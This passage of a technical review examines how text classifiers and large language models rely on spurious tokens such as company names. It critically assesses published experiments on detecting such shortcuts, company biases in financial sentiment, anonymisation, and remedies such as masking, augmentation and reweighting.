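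They cite the last row as evidence that a model may ignore a pattern with a high odds ratio. This pattern is a poor example, though the general claim may be true. The evidence for its odds ratio is thin. Its published frequency and reliability fit just six of the 1,500 pairs held back, five of them contradictions, and one more pair with another label would have halved the ratio. The test of whether BERT uses the pattern is also weak. The average fall of 7.4 points is close to the 7.9 points for negation words, but it comes from 27 edited pairs instead of 421. Measured in standard deviations, the effect is larger than the one for negation (0.32 against 0.28), and a reliable test of an effect that size at the 1% level would need about 120 pairs. Every pair with this pattern also has a negation word in its second sentence, and both models react to those words. The result therefore leaves open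 whether BERT uses the pattern.

The pattern "there", "was", "is" or "are" followed by "no" or "none" has an odds ratio of 5.4, but removing it from 78 pairs had almost no effect on RoBERTa's predictions. With the same labelled data and the same edits, BERT's predictions clearly changed. Two models can therefore learn different things from the same correlation, and inspecting the data alone would not reveal the difference.

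Some of the edits may also have changed the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found that five had arguably done so, for instance by softening "never" to "rarely", though on a more lenient reading all 50 had kept the label. Five changes in 50 would matter because the effects are modest. If a tenth of the edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the probability of contradiction fell by 60 percentage points on each, those edits alone would produce an average fall of 6 points.

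A correct edit can also make a text harder to classify. For example, removing the word overlap from an entailment pair means paraphrasing the second sentence, so the model must match different words with the same meaning. The probability it assigns to entailment may fall because this inference is harder, not because the model relied on shared words. Testing paraphrases of the same pairs that keep the overlap would help distinguish these explanations.

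The effects were far larger in online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. All ten patterns passed for both models. For BERT, removing terms for racial or ethnic groups lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 48 points, and removing religious terms lowered it by 43. These edits, too, removed several patterns at once. When GPT-4o had to remove one pattern and keep the others, all of them except interjections still passed for BERT.

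### Why film reviews gave no result

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on two collections of film reviews, SST-2 (mostly single sentences) and IMDB (full reviews). It selected ten patterns from each. Five from SST-2 and eight from IMDB occurred in enough reviews to test, and BERT failed to react to any of them. The average change was 0.3 points for SST-2 and 0.7 points for IMDB.

The patterns were lists of opinion words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". An edited review has to stay positive, so it must express the same approval in other words. Suppose a logistic regression gives "excellent" a weight of 1.5 and the words of "a joy to watch" a combined weight of 1.4. Replacing one with the other changes the sum by only 0.1, although the classifier relies heavily on both. GPT-4o's instructions ruled out plain synonyms, but the code checks only for the words on its list.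 A full IMDB review of about 230 tokens also usually contains many other opinion words. The null result therefore suggests that BERT treats different expressions of praise alike, as a good sentiment classifier should, and doesn't show that BERT ignores "excellent".

Ravuru and Srivastava expected the null result because opinion words express what a sentiment label measures, and they present it as a sign that the procedure filters out genuine words. But insults are just as central to what makes a comment toxic, and removing words like "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect in the toxicity test, about 67 points. Another experiment also casts doubt on their interpretation. When they erased information about the eight IMDB patterns from BERT's internal vectors, its accuracy fell from 92% to 72%, so the model had been using something closely related to those words. The film-review tests also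 cover only one model and one training run.

None of the tested patterns was a name, although Wang and Culotta's film-review classifier had given "Spielberg" and "Seagal" large weights. Names suit this kind of test better than opinion words do, because replacing "Spielberg" with "the director" doesn't remove any praise. But the search is unlikely to find a director named in only one review out of 1,000, because GPT-4o could suggest only patterns that recurred within a batch of 40 texts, and such a name almost never appears twice in a batch. The same search might well find "Tesla" in the imaginary month of market posts, where a tenth of the posts mention it, or about four per batch.

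### Adding the company's name to a prompt

Large language models that classify through prompting can be biased for or against particular companies without having been given any labelled posts. Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024) tested for this in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, using passages on financial performance from Japanese companies' earnings reports published between 2019 and 2023. They prompted seven models to rate each passage from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with the company's name in the prompt and once without. They measured bias as the difference between the two scores.

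The table gives the share of passages whose score changed when the prompt included the name, calculated from their counts.

| Model | Higher with the name | Lower with the name | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 5% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 9% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7% | 4% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 5% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3% | 16% | 19% |
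| Qwen2-7B | 1% | 2% | 3% |

Nearly all the changes were one point. Qwen2-7B looks the steadiest, but it gave a usable pair of scores for fewer than 1,900 passages, compared with about 10,000 for each of the others. Naming the company usually raised GPT-4o's score and lowered Claude 3 Haiku's, so the effect is partly a general response to the presence of a name. Adding a third condition with an invented company name would separate that response from bias about the particular company.

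Other features of the design could raise or lower the figures. A language model can give different scores to the same prompt, so some changes may be random. The passages can also name the company (the printed example mentions Nissan), so the prompt "without" the name sometimes still contains it, which would hide some of the bias.

Nakagawa and colleagues also found that companies whose sentiment scores GPT-4o raised had stronger recent share performance, on average, than those whose scores it lowered. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern. A bank that switched between the two models could therefore see its sentiment scores change even if the news had not.

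They then checked whether shares in the favoured companies did better afterwards. Over the next 60 trading days, companies that GPT-3.5 had marked up beat those it had marked down by 1.4 percentage points. But across seven models and four time horizons, three of the 28 comparisons were significant at the 10% level, which is about the number one would expect from chance.

Researchers looked for such preferences before these models existed. Nakagawa and colleagues cite *Buy Tesla, Sell Ford*, a 2022 paper in which Chuang and Yang assessed the stock market preferences of pretrained language models.

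### Preferences when the evidence is balanced

An opinion about a company should matter most when the text gives no clear answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, created that situation on purpose for 427 large American companies. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent equal numbers of reasons to buy and to sell each share, every one of them worth a 5% move in the price. Six other models then had to choose between buying and selling, ten times per company, with the reasons in random order. The preference score for a company is

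$$\pi=\left|\frac{N_{\text{buy}}-N_{\text{sell}}}{10}\right|$$

A model that always makes the same choice scores 1. The baseline is about 0.25 rather than zero, the average for a model that chose at random, because ten tosses of a fair coin seldom split evenly. Llama 4 Scout averaged between 0.75 and 0.96 depending on the industry, while GPT-4.1 averaged between 0.34 and 0.48.

The score also has no sign, so a model that always sells gets the same 1 as a model that always buys. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest quarter of the companies and 0.67 for the smallest. This shows only that the model's choices about large companies were more consistent, though Lee and colleagues describe it as a preference for them. Their explanation, that there is more training text about well-known companies, is compatible with either a preference or greater consistency.

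They then added evidence against each model's choice to see how often the model would change it. When all the evidence opposed the choice, every model changed its decision almost every time. When three reasons opposed the choice and two supported it, the models changed their decisions far less often, and those with the strongest preferences did so least. As in the "Tesla demand looks weak" example, a favourable association outweighs the evidence in the text, but here the model did not learn the association from labelled posts.

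The follow-up *Your AI, On a Dial* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) kept the sign. Llama 4 Scout chose to buy in 81% of its decisions and Qwen3-8B in 79%, while Gemma 4 12B and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model were close to 50%. Despite its even split overall, Mistral's model may lean towards buying some companies' shares and selling others, since it averaged between 0.32 and 0.47 in the 2025 experiment, above the 0.25 that chance would produce.

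Park and colleagues could shift a model's overall balance between "buy" and "sell" by adding a constant to the activation of a single neuron. Setting Qwen3-8B to an even balance changed 30% of its decisions. In their example, both JPMorgan and NVIDIA changed from "buy" to "sell". They note that this adjustment gives no control over preferences for individual companies. It resembles lowering the bias of a logistic regression, which lowers the bullish score of every post but leaves the weight of "Tesla" unchanged.

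Both experiments changed more than the company name, because Gemini wrote different reasons for each company. Some reasons may have been more convincing than others. Pairing one fixed set of reasons with all 427 names would remove that difference, but it would create some odd combinations, such as a bank with a promising new drug.

### What anonymising a text costs

Hiding names might keep them from distorting predictions. Finance researchers often do this for another reason, hoping that a placeholder such as "FIRM_1" will stop a language model from using what it has read about the company's later history. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined what information the model loses when names are hidden.

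They give the example of a company that will lay off 10,000 employees. This is a sign of deeper trouble at a struggling retailer, but it may be a sign of discipline at a very profitable technology company. Hiding the name and the number makes the two announcements read the same. The company's name helps a reader interpret the opinion or fact beside it, even though the name isn't an opinion.

For their main test, Wu and colleagues used 2,488 transcripts of companies' earnings calls, all from after October 2023, when the training data of their model, GPT-4o-mini, ended. The model estimated from each transcript how likely the company's credit rating was to fall within a year. The researchers then measured how much the actual frequency of downgrades rose with each standard-deviation increase in the model's estimate.

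| Version of the transcript | Rise in downgrades (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 |
| All names, numbers, dates and places masked | 4.7 |
| Masked and paraphrased by a language model | 4.9 |
| Masked, except people and organisations | 5.8 |
| Masked, except numbers and dates | 5.8 |
| Masked, except places | 4.9 |

Anonymising the transcripts reduced the estimates' predictive strength by about a fifth. When a regression included the estimates from both the original and the masked transcripts, the masked ones added nothing. Keeping either the names of people and organisations or the numbers and dates recovered most of the loss, so the two kinds of detail seem partly to substitute for each other. The first two figures have a 95% margin of error of about two points either way, so the differences between the rows are less certain than they look.

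GPT-4o-mini often judged the same passage differently when the transcript was masked. Wu and colleagues asked it to score ten credit risks and quote its evidence for each. It rated most of the risks higher when masking hid who was speaking. Wu and colleagues attribute about three fifths of the lost predictive power to the model judging the same passages differently, and the rest to it choosing different passages.

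With the simpler masking method, GPT-4o-mini could still name the company in 67% of the transcripts, presumably from its products and the description of its business. The method that also paraphrased the text reduced this to 9%.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, found that hiding only the company's name and ticker barely affected a classifier's performance. They used 41,640 analysts' reports on American shares from 2017 to 2026. A language model scored each report on ten questions about the company's prospects, and a logistic regression used the scores to predict whether the analyst had raised or lowered the target price. Its AUC was 0.860 both with and without the name and ticker in the text.

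The two results are compatible. Kim and Lim left the forecasts and other figures in place, whereas the first masking method in the credit-rating test replaced 19% of the text. Analysts also state their opinions outright in their reports, so context matters less for the prediction. Masking the name may also have left the company identifiable. A masked passage that Kim and Lim print from a report on NVIDIA still mentions the keynote at GTC, NVIDIA's own conference. An unchanged AUC could therefore mean that the name had little influence, or that the model could still identify the company from other details.

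### Labels, pretraining and time

A name's effect on a prediction can come from labelled posts or from pretraining text. In the MNLI tests, the shortcuts came largely from the labelled pairs. Pretraining must also have affected which shortcuts each model learned, since BERT and RoBERTa had the same labels but used different patterns. In the two investment experiments, the researchers gave the models no labelled market posts, so the models' preferences came from earlier training. FinMA and FinGPT had both pretraining and fine-tuning on financial text, and a flipped label doesn't show which stage caused the preference.

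A developer could separate the effect of the fine-tuning labels from that of pretraining by fine-tuning two copies of one model, one on the original posts and one on posts with the company names randomly shuffled. Shuffling breaks the link between name and label but leaves the effects of pretraining in place. If replacing "Tesla" with "the company" changes the bullish probability by 12 points in the first copy and 3 points in the second, the labels account for about 9 of the 12 points.

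How an association goes out of date depends on its source. A classifier fitted to last month's posts can learn a new association for "Tesla" at the next monthly update, but a prompted model keeps the associations from its training data until its developer releases a new version, however much sentiment has changed.

Most of these experiments reveal little about the effect of changes in the relationship between words and labels. Nakagawa and colleagues pooled five years of reports, and Lee and colleagues describe their own results as a snapshot. Wu and colleagues did compare transcripts from before and after the end of GPT-4o-mini's training data, and found that its estimates predicted downgrades about equally well in both periods. This comparison tested whether the model remembered the outcomes, but it did not test what happens when a company's reputation reverses.

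A swap test can help link a drop in performance to a particular word if it is run on posts from before and after a reversal. For "Tesla dump", the old classifier predicts 63%, which was correct in the training month, but the correct figure then fell to 22%. Without "Tesla", it predicts 30% in either month, so removing the name makes the prediction worse before the change and better after it. New vocabulary or harder topics would not produce this pattern, because they affect the original and edited posts alike. On StockTwits, such a test could connect the monthly drops in F1 to particular company names, which Guo and colleagues' correlations could not do.

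## What trials of remedies show

If spurious tokens cause the monthly drop in F1 on StockTwits, reducing their influence should make the drop smaller. Guo and colleagues tried two remedies that other researchers had developed for different kinds of text, and one of their own. They set up each remedy on posts from January 2014 to June 2015 and tested it on posts from July 2015 to December 2016, updating the models every month.

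| Model | Remedy | F1, same month | F1, next month | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 80.1 | 78.1 | 2.05 |
| BERT | token masking | 78.0 | 75.9 | 2.18 |
| BERT | counterfactual augmentation | 76.9 | 74.9 | 2.02 |
| BERT | detector and past models | 80.1 | 78.7 | 1.42 |
| RoBERTa | none | 81.9 | 80.3 | 1.62 |
| RoBERTa | token masking | 81.1 | 79.1 | 1.98 |
| RoBERTa | counterfactual augmentation | 79.7 | 77.6 | 2.09 |
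| RoBERTa | detector and past models | 81.9 | 80.6 | 1.26 |
| FinBERT | none | 77.5 | 75.4 | 2.01 |
| FinBERT | token masking | 76.6 | 74.5 | 2.08 |
| FinBERT | counterfactual augmentation | 73.9 | 72.0 | 1.91 |
| FinBERT | detector and past models | 77.5 | 76.1 | 1.36 |

The two borrowed remedies, masking and augmentation, lowered every score, and neither reduced any drop by more than 0.1 points. Only the third remedy helped, and it does not involve finding spurious tokens.

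### Masking the most volatile tokens

Masking replaces chosen tokens with a placeholder in both the training and test posts, so the model cannot use them. To choose the tokens, Guo and colleagues took the attention-based importance score described earlier and computed it for each token in each of the first 18 months. They ignored tokens that appeared fewer than ten times in a month and masked the 250 whose scores varied most between months.

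Masking lowered BERT's F1 by 2.1 points in the month the model was trained on and by 2.2 points in the next month. The drop was also slightly larger in the next month for the other two models. If the masked tokens had been unstable shortcuts, the drop should have been larger in the training month, because such shortcuts help less, or do harm, a month later. The masked tokens therefore seem to have carried information that was still useful in the next month.

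However, the loss may be due to a difference in the amount of training data. Guo and colleagues describe training a new series of models on the masked posts, starting in July 2015. If they had updated the unmasked models since January 2014, those models were trained on 18 more months of posts.

The choice of tokens is also questionable. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, designed the method with safeguards that the StockTwits version lacks. They first rank tokens by importance and compare the ranking with one from another dataset for the same task, assuming that "good" matters in every kind of review but "Spielberg" only in film reviews. Next they replace each candidate with synonyms. If changing "bread" to "loaf" makes the model much less accurate, it was probably relying on the word itself rather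 than its meaning. Finally, human annotators check the list. The table shows what share of the top 50 tokens at each step the annotators confirmed as spurious.

| Dataset | Ranked by importance | After comparing datasets | After swapping synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Guo and colleagues compared months instead of datasets and reported no synonym or human check, so their 250 tokens correspond roughly to the middle column. Almost any proportion of them could be truly spurious. A genuine word such as "dump" can also vary in importance, because people write about dumping shares more in some months than in others.

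The list may have missed "Tesla" altogether, for two further reasons. In the original method, a token's score gets a minus sign when the model predicts the negative label, so a name's score would change sign if its association with the labels reversed. The StockTwits formula has no minus sign, so a complete reversal can leave the score unchanged. Ranking tokens by how much their scores vary also favours rare tokens, since an average over 10 posts fluctuates by chance about ten times as much as an average over 1,000. Even if the list did include "Tesla", masking it would leave the ticker TSLA and the names of the company's cars in place.

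Masking can also fail because much of the drop does not come from stale weights. Hiding a name can address only a change in the label that a given input should get, which *Drift Happens* (2026) calls concept drift, and not new topics or a change in the overall mood. *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (2026) warns that several such changes often happen together, that different ones dominate in different periods, and that treating them as one can hide their separate effects.

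A control experiment could help separate these explanations. It would mask all company names and tickers for one model, and an equal number of equally common words, chosen at random, for another. If names cause the drop, masking them should reduce it more than masking the random words does.

Masking also had modest results in its original trials. Wang and colleagues trained BERT models on one kind of review and tested them on another, in six combinations. Masking the confirmed tokens during training raised accuracy by at most 1.4 points and lowered it slightly in one combination.

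They also trained a model to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which few surgeons were women and few of the other physicians were men. Masking shortcuts in the training data narrowed the gap in accuracy between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9, mainly because accuracy on women's biographies fell from 99.5% to 92.4%. Accuracy on men's fell from 94.0% to 93.3%. Masking in both training and testing, as Guo and colleagues did, kept overall accuracy at 97% and left a gap of 4.6 points.

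### Adding posts with the opposite meaning

Counterfactual augmentation is meant to make the spurious token uninformative without removing it. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, give the example of a negative review, "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". The method replaces "boring" with its antonym "interesting", labels the result positive, and adds it to the training data, so that "free" appears once under each label. In their experiment, the weight of "free" moved from −1.41 to −0.92, and that of "awesome" from 0.58 to 1.84.

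In the imaginary month, 900 posts about Tesla are bullish and 100 are bearish. If every post had an edited twin with the opposite label, there would be 1,000 of each, and the name would carry no information about the label. If only half the posts under each label contain a word that the software can reverse, the counts become 950 bullish and 550 bearish. With the other posts edited at the same rate, the weight of "Tesla" as a lone token falls from 1.8 to 0.4. Posts with no opinion word to reverse, such as "Tesla earnings tomorrow", get no twin, and these are the posts in which a model is most likely to rely on the name.

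Wang and Culotta tested logistic regressions on ordinary reviews and on reviews that people had minimally edited to reverse the sentiment. The table gives the accuracy on full-length film reviews.

| Texts added to the training data | Ordinary reviews | Edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 61.5% |
| Automatic edits of opinion words found by software | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Automatic edits of 282 opinion words chosen by people | 77.3% | 85.7% |
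| Edits written by people | 81.8% | 86.9% |

They attribute the losses on ordinary reviews to the new classifiers relying less on the spurious correlations, which still hold in those reviews. That can't be the whole explanation, since training on edits written by people gave the best result on the edited reviews with no loss on the ordinary ones. Poor automatic edits probably contributed to the losses. The edited test reviews also resemble the added training texts, so they are an easier test than next month's posts would be.

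Automatic edits are likely to be worse on StockTwits. To find opinion words, Guo and colleagues removed a word from a post and looked for a very similar post with the opposite label. If they found one, they took the word to be a cause of the label. They accepted 434 of 1,000 candidates. Wang and Culotta's software had accepted 32 words for film reviews, and people judged 27 of those correct. A company name can easily pass the StockTwits test. If one user tags "Tesla earnings tomorrow" as bullish and another tags "Ford earnings tomorrow" as bearish, the names appear to account for the difference. Antonyms are also a problem, because a general dictionary may give "tall" as the opposite of "short", while a trader would say "long".

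Augmentation also makes the training data less bullish than the test data, because each edited post gets the opposite label. This probably explains only a little of the 3.2 points that BERT lost in the same month. When Guo and colleagues balanced the labels over the full three years by duplicating bearish posts, BERT's same-month F1 fell by 0.7 points.

### Detecting likely errors and consulting past models

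Guo and colleagues' method leaves the sentiment model unchanged and adjusts some of its predictions. A detector flags posts that the current model will probably get wrong, and a formula combines the predictions of recent models for those posts.

To train the detector, they took a sentiment model from one month and posts from that month and the next two. They kept only posts that the model from the post's own month classified correctly. They labelled a post out-of-distribution if the first month's model got it wrong, and in-distribution if it got it right. The detector is a small neural network that takes the sentiment model's vector for the whole post as input. The same detector is used for all months.

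For BERT, the detector found 86% of the out-of-distribution posts, but only 23% of the posts it flagged belonged in that group. Together with its 80% recall on the other posts, these figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 posts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model wrong | 56 | 9 | 65 |
| Current model right | 187 | 748 | 935 |

With only two labels, a perfect detector of errors would make the rest of the method unnecessary, since reversing each flagged prediction would correct it. With this detector, reversing the predictions would correct 56 posts and spoil 187. The method instead predicts the label of a flagged post with a weighted sum,

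$$\hat y_{t+1}=\alpha_0M_t(x)+\alpha_1M_{t-1}(x)+\alpha_2M_{t-2}(x)$$

where M_t(x) is the current model's prediction for post *x*, and M_{t−1} and M_{t−2} are the models from the two months before. Guo and colleagues estimated the weights α from the first 18 months of data (their formula also has an error term). Statisticians call this an autoregressive model when it predicts the next value of a series from its previous values.

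Suppose the three models give "Tesla earnings tomorrow" bullish probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted average is 66%. Combining the models helps if the latest month's enthusiasm was temporary, but not if opinion has just turned against Tesla for the first time in a year, because all three models then share the outdated association.

The method cut the drop by 22% to 32%, raising next-month F1 by 0.4 to 0.7 points. Guo and colleagues applied it only to the next month's posts, so the new drop is the difference between one model's score in the same month and the score of a combination of models in the next. Combining several models often improves predictions even when nothing has changed. They report neither a simple average of the three models on all posts nor a combination applied to same-month posts, so the smaller drop is weak evidence that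 the method corrects for change over time. It is even weaker evidence that the method corrects for spurious tokens, because the detector flags errors of any origin.

*Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* (2025) describes a more flexible design, in which a trained network routes each text among components that specialise in different periods. In tests that removed parts of the system, the routing contributed most to performance over time.

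### Deleting words that are probably spurious

Wang and Culotta's method of choosing tokens was more reliable than volatility because their word classifier was trained on 200 to 300 words that people had marked as spurious or genuine. They deleted words from a sentiment or toxicity classifier in order of their predicted probability of being spurious, then measured performance separately on the majority group, where the spurious word points to the right label, and on the minority group.

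Removing selected words raised AUC on the minority group by up to 20 points for film reviews and up to 30 for Kindle reviews. AUC on the majority group fell by about 20 points in both datasets. Because the majority group was larger, overall performance gradually declined. Removing words in random order did much worse on the minority group of film reviews, so the improvement depended on which words were removed.

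These results are direct evidence that spurious words cause errors in the minority group. They also show how large that group must be for deletion to improve predictions overall. If the changes were in accuracy, a 20-point gain on the minority group and a 20-point loss on the majority group would cancel out when the groups were the same size. With a 30-point gain and the same loss, they would cancel out when the minority group made up 40% of the affected texts. In the imaginary month, the minority group makes up 10% of the posts about Tesla, and after the mood has turned it makes up 60%, so deletion would lower overall accuracy before the change and raise it afterwards.

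The gains in toxicity detection, up to 20 points of accuracy for Wikipedia comments and 30 for tweets, are harder to interpret. Wang and Culotta considered only words associated with the toxic label, so the minority group consists entirely of non-toxic texts. A classifier that labeled every text non-toxic would be 100% accurate on this group. Deleting almost any word with a positive toxicity weight makes the classifier less likely to predict "toxic", which raises accuracy on the group whether or not the word is spurious.

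### Training a second model on names

Masking and deletion remove a token outright. Zhu and colleagues found a way to keep names in the text while discouraging a fake-news detector from relying on them. During training, they pair the detector with a second model that sees only the names of people, places and organisations in each item. The prediction comes from a weighted sum of the two scores,

$$\hat y=\sigma\big(0.8\,r_{\text{text}}+0.2\,r_{\text{names}}\big)$$

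where σ is the logistic function. An additional penalty makes the names-only model predict the label as well as it can by itself. After training, Zhu and colleagues discard the names-only model and use the detector alone.

The method works because a model learns from its errors. Suppose an item about Donald Trump is real, and the detector's score for "real" is 0. By itself, the detector would give a 50% probability that the item is real, an error of 0.50. If the names-only model has learned that Trump items are usually real and gives a score of 3, the combined score is 0.6 and the probability is 65%. The error falls to 0.35, so training does less to teach the detector the same association.

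Zhu and colleagues trained five kinds of detector on Weibo items from 2010 to 2017 and tested them on items from 2018, when most items about Trump were fake. The method raised F1 averaged over the two labels by 1.1 to 2.6 points. On GossipCop, an English collection also split by time, the gain was 0.1 to 1.1 points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that names matter less there because the articles are about five times as long and contain more evidence of other kinds.

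The method was also tested on ten months of 2021 data from a fake-news detection system in actual use, with 30,977 real items and 774 fake ones. F1 rose by 0.6% to 2.6% in relative terms, although one detector's accuracy fell by 0.8%. The paper omits the scores themselves for business reasons. The best detector was put into service and handles thousands of suspicious items a day.

These results are the most relevant to the Tesla example, because the remedy targets names and the test data come from a later period. The gains are small next to the loss of about 10% that Zhu and colleagues cite for time-ordered splits, so either names cause only part of that loss or the method removes only part of their influence. Some of the gain may also come from randomly deleting or masking some words and names during training, a common way to make models less dependent on any single token. The published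 comparisons include this step along with the names-only model. A breakdown by name would have been useful, because if the method works as intended, most of the improvement should be on items about people such as Trump and Messi, whose records had reversed.

### Balancing the groups

Another approach is to balance the training data. The 10,000 posts in the imaginary month fall into four groups by label and by whether they mention Tesla: 900 bullish and 100 bearish posts that mention it, and 5,400 bullish and 3,600 bearish posts that don't. Keeping 100 posts from each group removes the correlation between name and label but discards 9,600 posts.

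Deep feature reweighting largely avoids this drawback. It first trains the language model, which produces the vectors, on all 10,000 posts, then retrains only the classifier head on the 400 posts in the balanced groups.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this remedy to online comments, using patterns their software had found to form the groups. They scored the models by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among 16 groups made up of toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% to 72.1%. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups reached 70.1% with BERT.

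Part of that improvement may have little to do with identity terms. In one comparison, Ravuru and Srivastava formed the groups using the ten single words most associated with a label, which were all insults and didn't refer to the eight identities. BERT's worst-group accuracy still rose to 64.8% on average, though it varied a lot between runs. Toxic comments are rare in this collection, so balancing the labels is enough to make a model predict "toxic" more often. That should help most with toxic comments the model used to miss, and would also explain the small fall in average accuracy.

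In the film reviews where edits had shown no effect on BERT, balancing the groups also barely changed accuracy, which was 92.1% before and 91.9% after. This supports the view that remedies work by reducing a model's reliance on a pattern.

No method was best for every task. On sentence pairs designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut, deep feature reweighting was no better than ordinary training. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to the word patterns being spread across three labels, which retraining only the head cannot reweight. A method that pairs the main model with one given only the shortcuts, much as Zhu and colleagues did with names, raised BERT's accuracy on the same pairs by 12.6 points to 65.0%. On the toxic comments, that method gained less than half as much as reweighting.

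Tan and colleagues compared 17 remedies with ordinary training on their reversed mixtures of sources and labels. Averaged over three datasets, worst-group accuracy was 57% for ordinary training and 65% after discarding texts until the groups were equal in size. Duplicating texts from the smaller groups gave 64%, deep feature reweighting 60%, and a method that directly minimises the loss on the worst group 57%. The two balancing methods were the simplest and did best, but they require a record of each text's source during training. On the hardest task, predicting deaths in hospital, both raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 47%, which is still below chance.

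A developer may not know which groups to balance. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and Ren (2025) observe that texts or images affected by a spurious feature tend to be scattered in a model's vector space. They use this scatter to find the affected examples without labels for the feature, then adjust the vectors to remove the feature's influence. On standard image and text tests, they report worst-group accuracy more than 20 points higher than with ordinary training.

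### Keeping the model close to its starting point

Chew and colleagues had found that fine-tuning moves the vector of a spurious word towards those of opinion words, so they tried to limit the movement. One version of their method adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$\lambda\sum_i\big(\theta_i-\theta_i^{0}\big)^2$$

where θ_i is one of the language model's weights, θ_i⁰ is its value before fine-tuning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A second version penalises changes in each token's vector. A third freezes the language model and trains only the classifier head. The fourth, prompt tuning, also freezes the language model but trains some extra input vectors along with the head.

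The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy after training on the filtered Amazon reviews, in which "book" was always positive and "movie" always negative.

| Training method | Reviews filtered the same way | Unfiltered reviews containing a planted word |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Language model frozen | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Penalty on changes in vectors | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Penalty on changes in weights | 95.3% | 91.3% |
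| Prompt tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unfiltered data | 94.8% | 95.6% |

Prompt tuning recovered almost all of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on familiar data by 1.5 points. Results were similar for toxic comments with "people" as the planted word, where the penalty on changes in weights raised accuracy from 50.3% to 80.9%, close to the 82.2% of a model trained on unfiltered data. Deep feature reweighting recovered less in both experiments, even when it retrained the head on a full set of unfiltered data. This fits Chew and colleagues' argument that the damage is in the vectors as well as the head.

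Ordinary regularisation doesn't have this effect. When Wang and Culotta varied the strength of a standard penalty on large weights in their logistic regression, accuracy on edited reviews improved by at most two points. That penalty pulls all weights towards zero, including those for both "free" and "boring", whereas Chew and colleagues' penalty pulls a model towards a state in which it already distinguishes "movie" from "disappointing".

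When researchers plant a spurious word, and so know that it causes the errors, limiting its influence removes most of them. Such remedies can therefore work, even though masking failed on StockTwits. But the planted words were perfect predictors, which makes them unusually harmful, and Chew and colleagues did not measure accuracy on later data. In a market, the penalty could also hinder useful learning. A model has to move some vectors to learn what "squeeze" means to traders, and monthly updates raised BERT's next-month F1 well above that of a model trained afresh. The method also does not protect against biases that a model acquired before fine-tuning, such as a preference for a particular company.

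### Recent posts or a long history

Training on a long history is a remedy that doesn't require identifying spurious tokens. If every month has the same number of posts about Tesla, and half are bullish in each of the first 19 months but 90% are in the twentieth, the bullish share is 52% in training data from all 20 months, compared with 90% in data from the latest month alone.

Models trained on a long history had a smaller drop in the month-by-month tests, as the spurious-token explanation predicts, and no other remedy tried on StockTwits made nearly as much difference. But most of these models also scored lower on the next month's posts. A long history dilutes temporary moods, but it also dilutes new slang and anything else that has recently become informative, so the smaller drop doesn't show that names were the cause.

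A compromise is to use all the data but give older months less weight. With exponential weighting, each month counts for a fixed fraction of the month after it. If the fraction is 0.8 and the history is long, the latest month gets 20% of the total weight and the latest five months get 67%. In the example, the bullish share of the weighted training data would be about 58%. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) models changes over time as random and suggests that this may explain why exponential weighting works well in practice. The best fraction depends on how long moods last. If enthusiasm for Tesla usually fades within weeks, older months should get more weight than if it lasts for a year. Guo and colleagues' three training strategies did not include exponential weighting.

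### What each remedy requires

The remedies differ most in what a developer has to know before using them. The drawbacks listed in the table come from the trials described above.

| Remedy | What the developer needs beforehand | Cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking volatile tokens | several months of labelled posts | 0.7 to 2.1 points of same-month F1 | StockTwits posts a month later |
| Masking confirmed tokens | a second dataset for the same task, and annotators | up to 4.8 points of overall accuracy | other kinds of review; biographies |
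| Counterfactual augmentation | opinion words and their antonyms | 2.2 to 3.5 points of same-month F1 on StockTwits | edited reviews; StockTwits posts a month later |
| Detector and past models | labelled later posts to train the detector; three saved models | extra computing for flagged posts | StockTwits posts a month later |
| Deleting predicted spurious words | 200 to 300 words labelled by people | about 20 points of AUC on the majority group of reviews | groups within reviews, comments and tweets |
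| Second model for names | software that recognises names | a second model during training; lower accuracy in one live test | fake news from later years |
| Balancing groups | the label of each text and whether it has the spurious feature | discarded or duplicated texts; 1.6 points of average accuracy for BERT on comments | comments, sentence pairs and reversed mixtures of sources |
| Staying close to the pretrained model | no list of tokens, but a suitable pretrained model | 0.4 to 11.2 points on familiar data, depending on the version | planted words in reviews and comments |
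| Training on a long history | old labelled posts | lower next-month F1 for most models | StockTwits posts a month later |
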